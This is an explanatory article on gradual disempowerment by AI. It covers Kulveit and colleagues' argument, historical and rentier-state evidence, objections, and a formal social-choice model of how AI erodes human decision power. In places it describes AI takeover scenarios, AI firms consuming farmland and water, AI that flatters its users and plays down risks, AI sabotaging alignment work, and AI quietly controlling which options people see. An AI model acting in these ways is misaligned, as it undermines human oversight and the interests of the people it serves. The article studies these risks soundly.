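# Gradual disempowerment by AI, and the argument that exclusion from decisions narrows which risks are recognised

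## What gradual disempowerment means

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture through many small steps, as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over work and judgment that people used to supply. It can happen without anyone seizing control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues named the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that the loss could become permanent and would then count as an existential catastrophe, a term that covers human extinction and any other irreversible ruin of humanity's prospects.

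The small steps are easiest to see in a single workplace, such as an invented city housing office where forty caseworkers decide which families get emergency accommodation. In the first year, an AI model drafts the caseworkers' letters and reports, which they correct and sign. (This much is already realistic. In *Humanity may be experiencing the five stages of AI grief*, Rodrik describes asking a chatbot for the kind of memo that White House economic advisers write, on a shortage of home care aides. He got detailed options with a fiscal accounting, plus a political strategy he had not asked for.) In the second year, the model ranks the applications, and caseworkers read only the top fifth. By the fourth year, it decides ordinary cases outright, and the six remaining caseworkers hear appeals using summaries the model writes. Families get an answer in two days instead of seven weeks, the office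 costs less to run, and the manager could defend each step to the city council.

On paper, residents have kept nearly all of their explicit influence, which means deliberate steering of an institution, for example by voting, striking, boycotting or suing. They still elect the council, and a family can still go to court. A strike has much less effect now, since six people walking out will not stop the office. Residents have lost most of their implicit influence, which people have when an institution needs their labour, taxes, compliance or attention. When the office ran on forty caseworkers, a rule that put a family on the street over a missing form had to be applied by someone who could find the form, bend the rule or object in a meeting, though nobody had designed this as a safeguard. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state's dependence on its people may matter more than elections do,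 and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

People can gradually lose influence through two channels. In the institutional channel, AI replaces people in the work and decisions on which institutions depend. In the epistemic channel, AI changes what people know, notice, believe or get to see. Both affect the housing office. Suppose the model ranks families in informal sublets low because they have little paperwork. The remaining caseworkers no longer read whole files, so they have become worse at noticing an odd refusal, and the councillors know the queue only through the model's reports. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux of the research institute RAND describes a threshold past which AI has shaped every option that people see. He says that reaching it might feel like a relief. Kulveit and colleagues discuss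 both channels, the institutional one mostly under the economy and the state and the epistemic one mostly under culture, but they do not use these names, which are adopted here for convenience.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people lose their share of influence but still live well. Output soars, the share that goes to wages falls toward zero, and people live on capital or state support while more and more economic activity serves purposes unrelated to them. As a cultural example, the paper cites the Indigenous peoples of North America, who can make and circulate their art more widely than ever but whose cultures are still marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people lose the ability to secure even basic needs. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they can no longer afford necessities,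 even in an economy that looks rich by the usual measures.

The relative version requires weaker assumptions about the future, but it is also less clearly a disaster. Kulveit and colleagues grant that its cultural form is "not obviously bad in and of itself". They object to the economic form because humanity could no longer direct resources toward ends of its own choosing, even if everyone were well fed. Readers who reserve the word "catastrophe" for death and destitution will not be persuaded by this objection.

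### Takeovers, power grabs and lost jobs

The housing model did what the office asked of it every day for four years. In the usual story of an AI takeover, by contrast, a system with its own aims outmanoeuvres the people around it and gains control fairly quickly. A good deal of safety research goes into alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Kulveit and colleagues argue that successful alignment would not be a sufficient remedy, because society can drift away from what people want even while each system follows its local instructions. They treat this drift as a danger in addition to that of a sudden takeover.

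Gradual disempowerment also differs from deliberate power grabs by people. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for them. One class covers harm from technology built by a scattered collection of creators, with no one primarily responsible, and others cover harm that criminals or states intend. Kulveit and colleagues observe that debate about AI and power has often focused on power concentrating in the hands of a few people, while they examine how people in general could lose power to AI systems. In practice, the two will probably overlap. A government that can police a city without human officers no longer has to worry that officers might refuse an order, which also helps anyone planning a coup.

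Unemployment matters to the thesis because wages, taxes and strikes supply much of people's leverage, but job loss and loss of leverage can easily occur separately. The city could have kept all forty caseworkers on full pay to click "approve", and they would still have lost their leverage. A recession can put millions out of work and leave every institution as dependent on people as before.

### Where the idea came from

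Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted existential risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is a sudden disaster that ends intelligent life. A whimper is slow: a "posthuman" civilisation arises and then evolves, gradually and irrevocably, until the things people value have disappeared or survive only in traces. Bostrom had in mind evolutionary selection, such as a race to colonise space in which the winners spend everything they have on sending out more colonisers, rather than office workers losing decisions to software. He too kept power grabs separate, since a small group that chose the goals of the first superintelligence could produce a shriek. But he defined existential risk to include any permanent and drastic curtailment of potential, and relative disempowerment could qualify only under a definition that broad. He also warned that near-term choices might set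 off a process that nobody could later halt. And he suspected a "good-story bias", by which people raised on films and novels overrate dramatic futures and underrate dull ones. If he was right, people are likely to overlook the risks of a future in which office software just keeps improving.

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, applied the idea of a slow catastrophe to machine learning. He thought the stock image of a malicious system surprising its creators was probably wrong. Machine learning, he wrote, will make people better at getting what they can measure, which could lead to a slow-rolling catastrophe. It can also produce "greedy" patterns that expand their own influence, and this can end in sudden breakdown. Some readers, including a writer at Vox, thought the slow half described a future without a violent takeover. Carl Shulman complained about this reading in the comments,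 and Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would come soon after the slow part, perhaps in about a year. He had focused on the slow part because it was the last stretch in which people could still have acted.

Shulman also doubted that the halfway states would be stable, and this doubt applies to the later versions too. He thought that people with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to build better-behaved AI and undo the damage, while people who had lost the power to undo it would go on to lose nearly everything. Kulveit and colleagues were not answering him, but their argument bears on this doubt. They argue that firms, states and individuals each have their own reasons to keep handing work over to AI, and that those who gain from this can use their gains to resist efforts to undo the damage. Whether that pressure would overcome a determined effort is an open question.

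Critch and Russell gave the most detailed picture in a short story they call the production web. Software assistants advise managers and then replace them. Automated companies close deals faster with one another than with companies that still employ people, so the holdouts fail. Eventually, a group of firms in materials, construction, utilities, freight and precision manufacturing can keep one another running without human input. Each firm has learned to pursue a mix of profit, size, market share and status by imitating human executives. Most of the people who lose their jobs get generous severance packages, and living standards rise almost everywhere. By the time people are sure that the web is working against them, they rely on it for their basic needs, and it is using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

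In their analysis Critch and Russell reduce the story to four steps:

1. AI spreads while it is useful to its users.
2. Competition pushes institutions to automate internally and to prefer automated trading partners.
3. People fail to agree on when, or how far, to slow down.
4. The closed loop of companies has no commercial reason to protect human well-being, and eventually does harm.

The argument depends most on its third step, and the real cases in the same paper give it mixed support. Critch and Russell cite the fossil fuel and tobacco industries, which people built and then found very hard to regulate. They also cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies knocked more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes, and people stepped in and reversed the damage. Lead in food is a closer comparison because the harm builds up too slowly for any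 one eater to notice, but regulators caught it.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gave a philosophical account of the contrast between fast and slow risks. Decisive risk is the possibility that a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale event that leads to extinction or unrecoverable decline. Accumulative risk builds up from smaller disruptions that weaken society's resilience until a triggering event brings on a collapse. In her imagined 2040, manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic upheaval and violations of rights have been worsening one another for years when an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. The table compares her two types with gradual disempowerment as Kulveit and colleagues describe it.

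| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems with local effects | Many AI systems that people adopt because they are useful |
| Spread | Rapid, through the whole global system | Along particular clusters of subsystems | Through economy, state and culture, each weakening the others |
| Ending | Immediate catastrophe | Slow build-up, a trigger, then collapse | Slow build-up with no trigger required; institutions may keep running |

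Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues differ in the last row. In Kasirzadeh's account, society becomes brittle and collapses, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that may hold together well but stop serving people. Kasirzadeh has to explain why this collapse would be permanent when humanity recovered from the fall of earlier civilisations, and she answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected. Kulveit and colleagues don't have to explain this, but they do have to explain why a world that still functions counts as a catastrophe.

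Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues published their paper in January 2025. A version of it, *Position*, appeared that July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues. The paper makes six claims, which it supports with reasoning and historical comparison rather than experiments. Its main addition to earlier work is an explanation of why economies, states and cultures served people tolerably well.

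### Public debate by late 2026

The Decoder's *Study warns* had summarised the paper for readers of technology news by February 2025, but the wider press took longer to cover it. The RAND interview came out in July 2026, and by that October CBS News had published an explainer for general readers, *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest*. As its headline suggests, the idea was still little known. Jay Chooi, who runs a company that tracks robotics capabilities, told CBS News that gradual disempowerment was at the top of his list of worries and was still outside "mainstream consciousness".

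The idea may have been more familiar inside the industry. Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, which an OpenAI employee adapted from a lecture at Harvard that autumn, describes an expectation that competition will push people out of their leading place in commerce and eventually in world affairs. The writer says this is the vision of the institutional future they encounter most often, and that people mostly whisper it or leave it unsaid. This is one insider's impression and is not backed by a survey.

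### The argument from exclusion

A second argument is that fewer risks are recognised because some groups have little or no say in AI research and governance. Their position in society and their daily work would have led them to raise risks that the people involved miss.

The argument from exclusion comes from political theory, social epistemology (the study of how groups come to know things) and critics of AI governance. The idea of gradual disempowerment came from researchers on AI safety and existential risk, and none of the writers in the history above makes the argument from exclusion. Kasirzadeh comes closest when she describes a "risk fragmentation problem", in which separate frameworks for social, catastrophic and existential risks leave blind spots where dangers can build up unnoticed. But she attributes these blind spots to the way experts divide up the subject, not to anyone's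 absence.

Combining the two arguments is therefore a reconstruction. They connect most naturally through what people can recognise, since Kulveit and colleagues warn that gradual disempowerment may cause harms that people cannot easily recognise in advance. If the list of recognised risks depends on who takes part in decisions, then removing people from decisions could progressively shorten that list. In the housing office, the thirty-four caseworkers who left were also the people most likely to have noticed what was happening to the families in sublets.

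## Why institutions might stop depending on people

Kulveit and colleagues build their case from six claims. Some describe how the world works now, and others describe what would follow if it changed:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that they always will. (Empirical)
2. They do so because people have both explicit and implicit influence over them. (Empirical)
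3. If they come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want. (Conditional)
4. Where they already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may collect those rewards more effectively than people do. (Conditional)
5. They affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse. (Empirical)
6. If they drift far enough, and especially if they drift together, people lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive. This would be an existential catastrophe. (Conditional, with a value judgement at the end)

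The conclusion applies only if AI does replace people across most of the economy and the state, and none of the six is a forecast that it will. Kulveit and colleagues argue for that forecast separately, based on the incentives that firms and governments face.

The second claim is about causes, which makes it easy to accept too quickly. If governments treat people decently mostly because of law, habit and moral belief, and would keep doing so if nobody's work mattered, then the third claim fails even if every job disappears.

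### The economy

Kulveit and colleagues use coffee to show how a market with no ethical rules of its own can still serve people. A city dweller can buy a cup because farmers, agricultural scientists, lorry drivers and baristas keep a supply chain going, mostly out of self-interest. She has money to spend because she works too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% goes to pay for labour.

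If AI replaces workers, they lose their wages. Unless something replaces that income, they spend less, and companies have less reason to produce what they want. If companies also let AI make decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers, people lose their say in how the economy runs as well as in what it makes.

Earlier machines wove cloth or did sums, and people moved into more complicated jobs. Kulveit and colleagues, following the economists Korinek and Stiglitz, argue that AI could take those too. In their simplified model, inspired by simulations from Korinek and Suh, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before AI has taken over every task. If something like this is right, a few years of rising wages would be poor evidence against their argument.

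Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why firms would stop depending on people. A logistics company whose managers review every routing decision will be slower than a rival whose software decides without review. Training a human expert takes years, while copying an AI program takes only computing power. Minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes apply to employees and have few equivalents for AI.

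Expectations about AI can begin to reduce institutions' dependence on people before AI can do the work well. A nineteen-year-old who thinks that software will soon do tax accounting has less reason to study it, and accounting firms have less reason to train her. After a few years there are fewer good accountants, so buying the software makes more sense.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this kind of reasoning is technological determinism, which treats technology as the main force in history and underrates what people do about it. He borrows an image from a book by Roland on war and technology, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through. Kulveit and colleagues offer a partial answer by citing research on competition between states, in which MacInnes and colleagues conclude that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether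 or not it is good for people". Any one firm can choose to keep its human managers, but it may go out of business if it does.

That answer is weaker where institutions face less competition. A hospital with no rival nearby can keep its staff for years if it accepts a bigger budget, and so could the city housing office.

The figures on labour support the first two claims better than they support the forecast. Kulveit and colleagues report that the US labour share has stayed near 60% for over a century, so labour-saving inventions did not make workers unnecessary. Economists disagree about how steady the share has been in recent decades, but even a clear fall could have causes other than AI. Counting the firms that use AI doesn't show much about whether they still need people either. The housing office would have counted as an adopter in its first year, when it still needed all forty caseworkers.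 Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to measure AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, which would track reliance on people more directly.

### The state

Governments have needed people for money, labour and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues follow Tilly, a historian of how states formed, who argued that this need made governments more responsive to their people. A government that wants skilled taxpayers builds schools, and one that wants a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think the same need helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies over two generations. If taxes on AI supplied most of its revenue, a government would have less reason to build schools.

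In a hypothetical country that taxes all income at 30%, AI triples total income while labour's share of it falls from 60% to 10%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Profits and other capital income | 40 | 270 |
| Total tax revenue | 30 | 90 |
| Tax revenue from wages | 18 | 9 |
| Wages' share of tax revenue | 60% | 10% |

With a single tax rate, wages' share of revenue equals their share of income. The treasury collects three times as much as before, although workers pay half as much tax. Total income would have to grow sixfold to keep the tax from wages at its original level. If a country taxed capital income at only 15%, wages' share of revenue would fall by even more, from 75% to about 18%.

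The table probably understates the change. In the "before" column, the government would have lost nearly all its revenue if every worker had stopped work, because factories and offices earn little without workers. In the "after" column, if AI runs the rest of the economy, the same stoppage would cost the government about a tenth of its revenue.

A government also needs people to serve in its army and police. It can't mistreat them or the communities they come from too badly, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. Individual officers can also refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints, and would help a government predict protests and break them up before they mattered. This part of the argument doesn't depend on wages, since a country could keep full employment and still automate its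 police.

Courts and public offices depend on judges, clerks and caseworkers, who use some discretion when they interpret and apply the law. If AI drafts the laws, interprets them and decides the cases, that discretion disappears. Kulveit and colleagues add that the law could become so intricate that citizens would need an AI to navigate it.

However, the discretion that lets a caseworker overlook a missing form also lets her deliberately lose one from a family she dislikes. Kulveit and colleagues concede that an AI-run administration might bring less petty corruption, lower crime and better services, which would give governments respectable reasons to want one. Governments would also worry about falling behind rival states, and some would like officials that never build their own power base or object on grounds of conscience.

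### States that live on oil

Some governments, known as rentier states, already live largely on outside income, usually from oil, rather than on taxes from their own people. Their rulers can keep taxes low and buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and people who pay little tax have less reason to get involved in politics. Kulveit and colleagues treat these states as a preview of a government that lives on taxes from AI.

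Political scientists have long disagreed about whether oil has this effect. Haber and Menaldo (2009), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on resources did not undermine democracy or hold back transitions to it. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the 2011 version of that study, which used data going back to 1800. For most of that time hardly any country produced much oil, and before 1918 none produced even $100 worth per person.

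Andersen and Ross split the data by period and found that from 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries moved to democracy at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, and at five times the rate of those producing over $500 worth of oil per person. Haber and Menaldo had also counted 45 of 53 resource-reliant states as helped or unaffected by their resources, since most had become more democratic over time. Andersen and Ross pointed out that this count had no control group of countries without oil, which had become more democratic much faster.

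Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the money. Until the 1970s, a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to give them better terms, and the profits went to the rulers.

If the profits from AI stay with a few companies that governments struggle to tax, the state still needs its ordinary taxpayers, and the history of oil before the 1970s suggests that little would change. The danger comes when the state collects the money, which it would have to do to share it out.

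The finding is also about autocracies that stay autocracies. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reviewed the wider research and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. Such evidence does not show that oil money turns established democracies into something else, which the comparison would have to show for a country such as France or the United States.

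Even autocracies with the same kind of income can treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and a single ruler had governed each since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 by 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. One explanation is that Oman's ruler faced a credible threat of revolt and built a welfare state to prevent it. A ruler with an automated police force would have less reason to fear a revolt.

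Norway is the usual counterexample. It started producing oil in 1973, and its people have benefited greatly. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2011), in *Mineral Rents and Social Development in Norway*, attribute this largely to what Norway already had before the oil: a stable democracy, a capable civil service, and so many regions and classes represented in politics that no small group could take the money for itself. A labour movement that had grown up with earlier industries pressed for the wealth to reach everyone. Norwegians have expensive petrol and good public health care, while politicians in many less democratic oil states keep influential citizens happy with cheap petrol and neglect health care for the majority.

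So a large income from outside the tax system does not by itself make a government neglect its people. But Norway's government still depends mainly on income from the work of Norwegians. Taxes from outside the petroleum sector came to just over 40% of mainland GDP in 2025, or roughly 1,800 billion kroner, according to Statistics Norway's *High and declining surplus*. The state's net cash flow from petroleum that year was around 664 billion, just over a third as much, according to the Norwegian government's *Revised national budget 2026*. Politicians can't spend the petroleum money freely either. It goes into a national fund, and a fiscal rule allows the government to draw on the fund without reducing its capital, as Norwegian Petroleum's *The government's revenues* (2025) explains.

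Oil also increased Norway's need for workers. Mehlum and colleagues write that oil income helped pay for a bigger public sector, while day care and subsidised education made it easier for women to take jobs. The share of women who were in the labour force roughly doubled from the 1950s to the 2000s, to nearly 80%. An AI boom would reduce the need for workers if it paid for public services and AI also staffed them. Norway is good evidence that a well-run democracy can survive a windfall, but its government still needed workers throughout.

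### How trouble spreads between systems

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can't count on the government to protect them from an economy that no longer needs them, or on voters to keep that government in check, because the ways in which economies, states and cultures influence one another don't inherently favour human interests. A company can use the same lobbyists to support a sensible safety rule or to get it scrapped. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to influence both policy and public attitudes.

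Redistribution is Kulveit and colleagues' best example of protection that backfires. In the invented country above, a government that taxed capital income at 50% would collect 135, more than twice what everyone used to earn in wages. Handing this out could leave people much better off. But people had some influence over the government when it needed their taxes, and they would lose that while coming to depend on its payments. The government could, for example, delay the cheques to a district that voted against it. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. People no longer have to worry about the market providing for them, but they rely more on the state just as it has less reason to listen to them. They expect a similar problem if governments step in to protect culture from AI, since this would give the state more power over what citizens see and hear.

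In many countries, pensioners live largely on state payments, yet politicians still fear them because they vote. This makes the prospect of institutions no longer depending on people's work look less alarming. A defender of the thesis would answer that these countries still depend on other people's work, and that the younger people who pay for pensions expect to receive their own later.

If economies, states and cultures all start out serving people tolerably well, the links between them might just as easily keep them that way. Kulveit and colleagues therefore need something that pushes all three away from serving people, and they propose that AI's usefulness to firms, states and individuals does this. The links would amplify that push rather than create it, so this part of the argument also depends on the forecast that AI will replace people widely.

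Jedlička complains that these scenarios contain only feedback that makes the risk worse, and none that checks it. This is too strong as a criticism of Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss checks between systems before arguing that they can fail. But they do not estimate how often the checks would fail, and they rely on examples chosen to show that failure is possible. (Jedlička also expects open social conflict over AI, which bears on whether people would notice the process and resist it.)

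### Who would own the machines

The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, contains the fullest reply to the paper's economic argument. The essayist accepts that human wages will disappear but denies that people in general must then lose control of the economy to AI. The essayist argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and good AI can invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to running costs, because it is easy to make more computing power. If the wages stay high, governments can tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people.

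The essayist also asks why AI would come to own anything, since competition doesn't require it. An owner can let an AI run her business unsupervised, keep the profits, and be as competitive as anyone else.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, considers a case closer to AI holding property. It proposes the A-corp, a legal form for companies run by AI agents, and responds to the worry that such companies would speed up gradual disempowerment. It argues that the returns from automation will go somewhere whatever legal form is available, and that protection against many kinds of disempowerment will have to be political. Even an A-corp has a human owner, who would not naturally be inclined to let an AI spend the company's assets on its own aims.

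The ownership objection seriously weakens the claim that everyone would lose economic power to AI. Kulveit and colleagues say little about how AI would acquire capital, mentioning only briefly that some systems might "effectively own themselves". But the objection offers much less reassurance to people who own nothing. The essayist says that only a small fraction of people would hold the capital, and agrees that economic power would become highly concentrated.

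Owners might not be safe either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Keeping one's share through such a change requires owning the right assets at the right time and having a state that enforces property rights. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on investments has nothing to fall back on if she loses them.

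### Whom the AI would serve

A second objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is that handing decisions to AI might be good, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. If AI systems really pursued what people want, letting the systems decide could give people more control over outcomes, and refusing could be a serious mistake.

The essayist also finds it hard to see how such AI could leave everyone powerless, including presidents and the heads of AI companies. These leaders would have truthful advisers to warn them. There are perhaps dozens of these leaders, they deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them reach agreements. After a couple of days' reading, the essayist guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power despite solved alignment are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned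 AI.

The essay also argues that slightly misaligned AI may not stay that way, because people will set millions of AI systems to work on alignment. Systems good enough to make progress will have better-aligned successors, and the problem will shrink, while systems misaligned enough to sabotage the work will cause an ordinary AI takeover. Gradual disempowerment would need AI to stay between these two cases for years.

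Much of this dispute depends on what "aligned" means. If aligned AI protects humanity's long-term interests, it rules out gradual disempowerment almost by definition. But if "aligned" means that AI does what its developer or owner asks without doing anything terrible, the housing model was aligned with the housing office. A government's AI would also have to serve somebody. If it serves the institution, the officials nominally in charge may end up approving whatever it produces. If it serves the president personally, the country has moved a long way toward dictatorship.

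Leaders might also give up power knowingly. An executive could accept a bargain in which she is rich and powerful for the rest of her life and her AI acts without human control afterwards. If enough rivals accept such bargains, an executive may need to accept one to keep up. Even leaders who agree that everyone should stop would have to decide how to divide the gains from stopping, and there is no obviously fair way to do that.

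The essayist then tries to build the best case for the other side, and finds it more convincing than expected. The scenario doesn't require anyone to seize power, or the AI to want it. It starts with about twenty leading AI companies, several competing blocs of countries, and hundreds of firms that adapt AI for particular customers. People who let their AI spend some of its time on worthless projects get ahead of their neighbours, so they come to believe nothing is wrong with it. They prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the long-term risks, and companies sell it to them. Careful people start fewer AI companies and hold a shrinking share of the wealth. Each person who joins in gains relative to the others, while humanity's total share falls.

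### Work and rights that might remain

People may keep some jobs because customers want a person to do them. Many parents would rather have a human teacher for a six-year-old, however good the software is. But parents without wages can't pay for one, and a government that no longer needs educated workers has less reason to.

Leverage also depends on how hard people are to replace. If only a few hundred engineers could restart the power grid, they would have more leverage than forty caseworkers did, but people in general would not share it. If a million people were competing for ten thousand teaching jobs, schools could end a teachers' strike quickly by replacing the strikers.

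People can also lose influence while keeping their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how people use AI assistants, argues that workers will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If these teams are faster and cheaper, they will outcompete people working without AI, even if the assistants change the teams' work so that it no longer reflects the values those people would have expressed. More and more of the economy's important work would then drift away from human values, even though every team still includes a person.

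People may keep their rights even if they lose their jobs to AI. Children and people too ill to work have legal rights in most countries, although nobody depends on their labour. Norway's voters kept their say over the oil money because they already had a say in government when it arrived, and most rich democracies would be in the same position if AI brought in a large income. This is probably the best reason to doubt the third of the six claims, but it is weaker than it looks because people who are useful to the state have always been there to defend the rights of those who are not. If almost everyone stopped being useful at once, rights would have to survive without that support.

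The British Crown is a popular example of formal power outlasting real power. Officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how much they collect or how it is spent. Voters could end up in a similar position, with little control over decisions made in their name. But English kings lost their power through open conflict rather than gradually and unnoticed. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him, and James II later lost his throne when he tried to rule against Parliament.

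## How to tell who holds a decision

Historians can see in hindsight that English kings lost their power, but noticing such a loss while it is happening requires a way to measure who holds a decision. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose one in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for RAND. They use social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into a single decision, to examine what happens to people's power when AI systems join the voters, replace them, or shape what they vote on.

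The model describes power in terms of coalitions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would lose that power by losing any one member. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them.

### Two AI systems on a committee of five

Suppose the city puts five people in charge of the housing office's rules, and they decide by majority vote. Any three of them can settle a question. Four can too, but they still could if one of them left, so only the groups of three are minimal coalitions. Five people can form ten such groups.

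AI systems then take two of the seats. The voting rule stays the same, so there are still ten minimal coalitions of three. People hold 60% of the seats and win any vote on which all three agree. But only one of the ten coalitions now consists entirely of people, and it loses its majority if one person dissents.

| AI seats | Human seats | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
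|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Moon and Boudreaux call this pathway AI enfranchisement. How bad it looks when AIs hold two of the five seats depends on which of two statistics "composition" means. The share of minimal coalitions that are all human has fallen to 10%, but people still make up 60% of the members of an average minimal coalition, the same as their share of the seats.

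The all-human share also exaggerates the loss in large bodies. If AI systems held ten seats in a legislature of 101, people would hold the other 91 and could easily outvote them. Yet only about one in 1,900 minimal coalitions would be all human, because almost every group of 51 members would include at least one of the ten.

Both statistics can understate the loss if the AI members vote alike, as two copies of the same model with the same briefing probably would. The pair then needs only one of the three people to win. If each person voted by tossing a coin, the pair would win seven times in eight. If all five members of the original committee tossed coins, each would be on the winning side eleven times in sixteen. Two people who always voted together would have the same advantage, but a city can create such a bloc without anyone noticing by buying one model for both seats.

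Another pathway is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people have decision-making roles. If the city abolishes two of the five original seats instead of giving them to AI, any two of the remaining three people can settle a question. The number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to three, and their size from three to two. If the city abolishes two more seats, one person decides everything. Every coalition is still all human, so an observer who looked only at the composition of coalitions would miss this loss. The housing office combined both pathways when it cut its caseworkers from forty to six and let the model decide ordinary cases.

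### Choosing what people vote on

AI can also gain power without a seat. In the pathway that Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control, it shapes which alternatives reach the people who decide. Merely ordering the votes can be enough. Suppose a three-person committee has money for a hostel, rent aid or more caseworkers, and its members rank these as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
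|---|---|---|---|
| Amin | Hostel | Rent aid | Caseworkers |
| Berg | Rent aid | Caseworkers | Hostel |
| Costa | Caseworkers | Hostel | Rent aid |

The hostel beats rent aid by two votes to one, rent aid beats caseworkers, and caseworkers beat the hostel. These majority preferences go round in a circle. The committee votes on two options, then puts the winner against the one left over:

- If it starts with the hostel against rent aid, the hostel wins and then loses to caseworkers.
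- If it starts with rent aid against caseworkers, rent aid wins and then loses to the hostel.
- If it starts with caseworkers against the hostel, caseworkers win and then lose to rent aid.

Whoever orders the votes can therefore pick the winner by saving it for last. Members could try to counter this by looking ahead. If the hostel is put against rent aid first, they can work out that the hostel would then lose to caseworkers, while rent aid would beat caseworkers. The first vote is therefore a choice between caseworkers and rent aid, and rent aid wins. But the person who orders the votes can still pick the winner, because each of the three options wins under one of the three orders, though not the same one as before.

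Circular preferences are fairly rare in a group this small. If each member is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, they occur in one in eighteen combinations (12 of 216). When one option beats each of the others, it wins whatever the order of the votes, as long as members vote for what they prefer.

Leaving an option off the list can change the outcome even when voters' preferences don't run in a circle, because an option that would have beaten every rival can't win if nobody puts it to a vote. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the pathways because people wouldn't know about the options that AI had excluded. In the housing office, the model might draft three ways to shorten the queue and never include accepting a neighbour's letter as proof of address. This could happen without any intent, since such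 letters may have been rare in the model's training data.

The committee still has three minimal coalitions of two people each, and none includes an AI, so counting seats and votes doesn't reveal agenda control. An observer has to treat drawing up and ordering the list as part of the decision. Political theorists studied this kind of power long before AI, usually in cases where human officials or business interests drew up the list.

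### The end state and Arrow's theorem

Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. They propose it as a reference point for tracking how close a society has come to a loss it can't reverse.

A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow helps to explain this end state. Arrow looked for a procedure that would turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group. He required that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too, and that the group's ranking of two options depend only on how people rank those two. He also required consistency: if the group ranks the hostel above rent aid and rent aid above caseworkers, it must rank the hostel above caseworkers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* recounts, he proved that the only procedures that meet these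 conditions make one voter a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

The committee's circular preferences show why. Suppose Amin and Costa together form a decisive coalition. Both prefer the hostel to rent aid, so the group ranks the hostel higher. Costa alone prefers caseworkers to rent aid. If the group agrees with her, she has overruled the other two. If it doesn't, it ranks rent aid at least as high as caseworkers and, to be consistent, must rank the hostel above caseworkers. Only Amin wanted that, so he has overruled the other two. Either way, Arrow's conditions extend that one person's power to every other choice. Repeating this reasoning reduces a larger decisive coalition to one person.

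Majority rule avoids the theorem's conclusion by giving up consistency. The five-seat committee can have ten minimal coalitions and no dictator, but it may then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. When that happens, whoever sets the order of the votes has power over the outcome.

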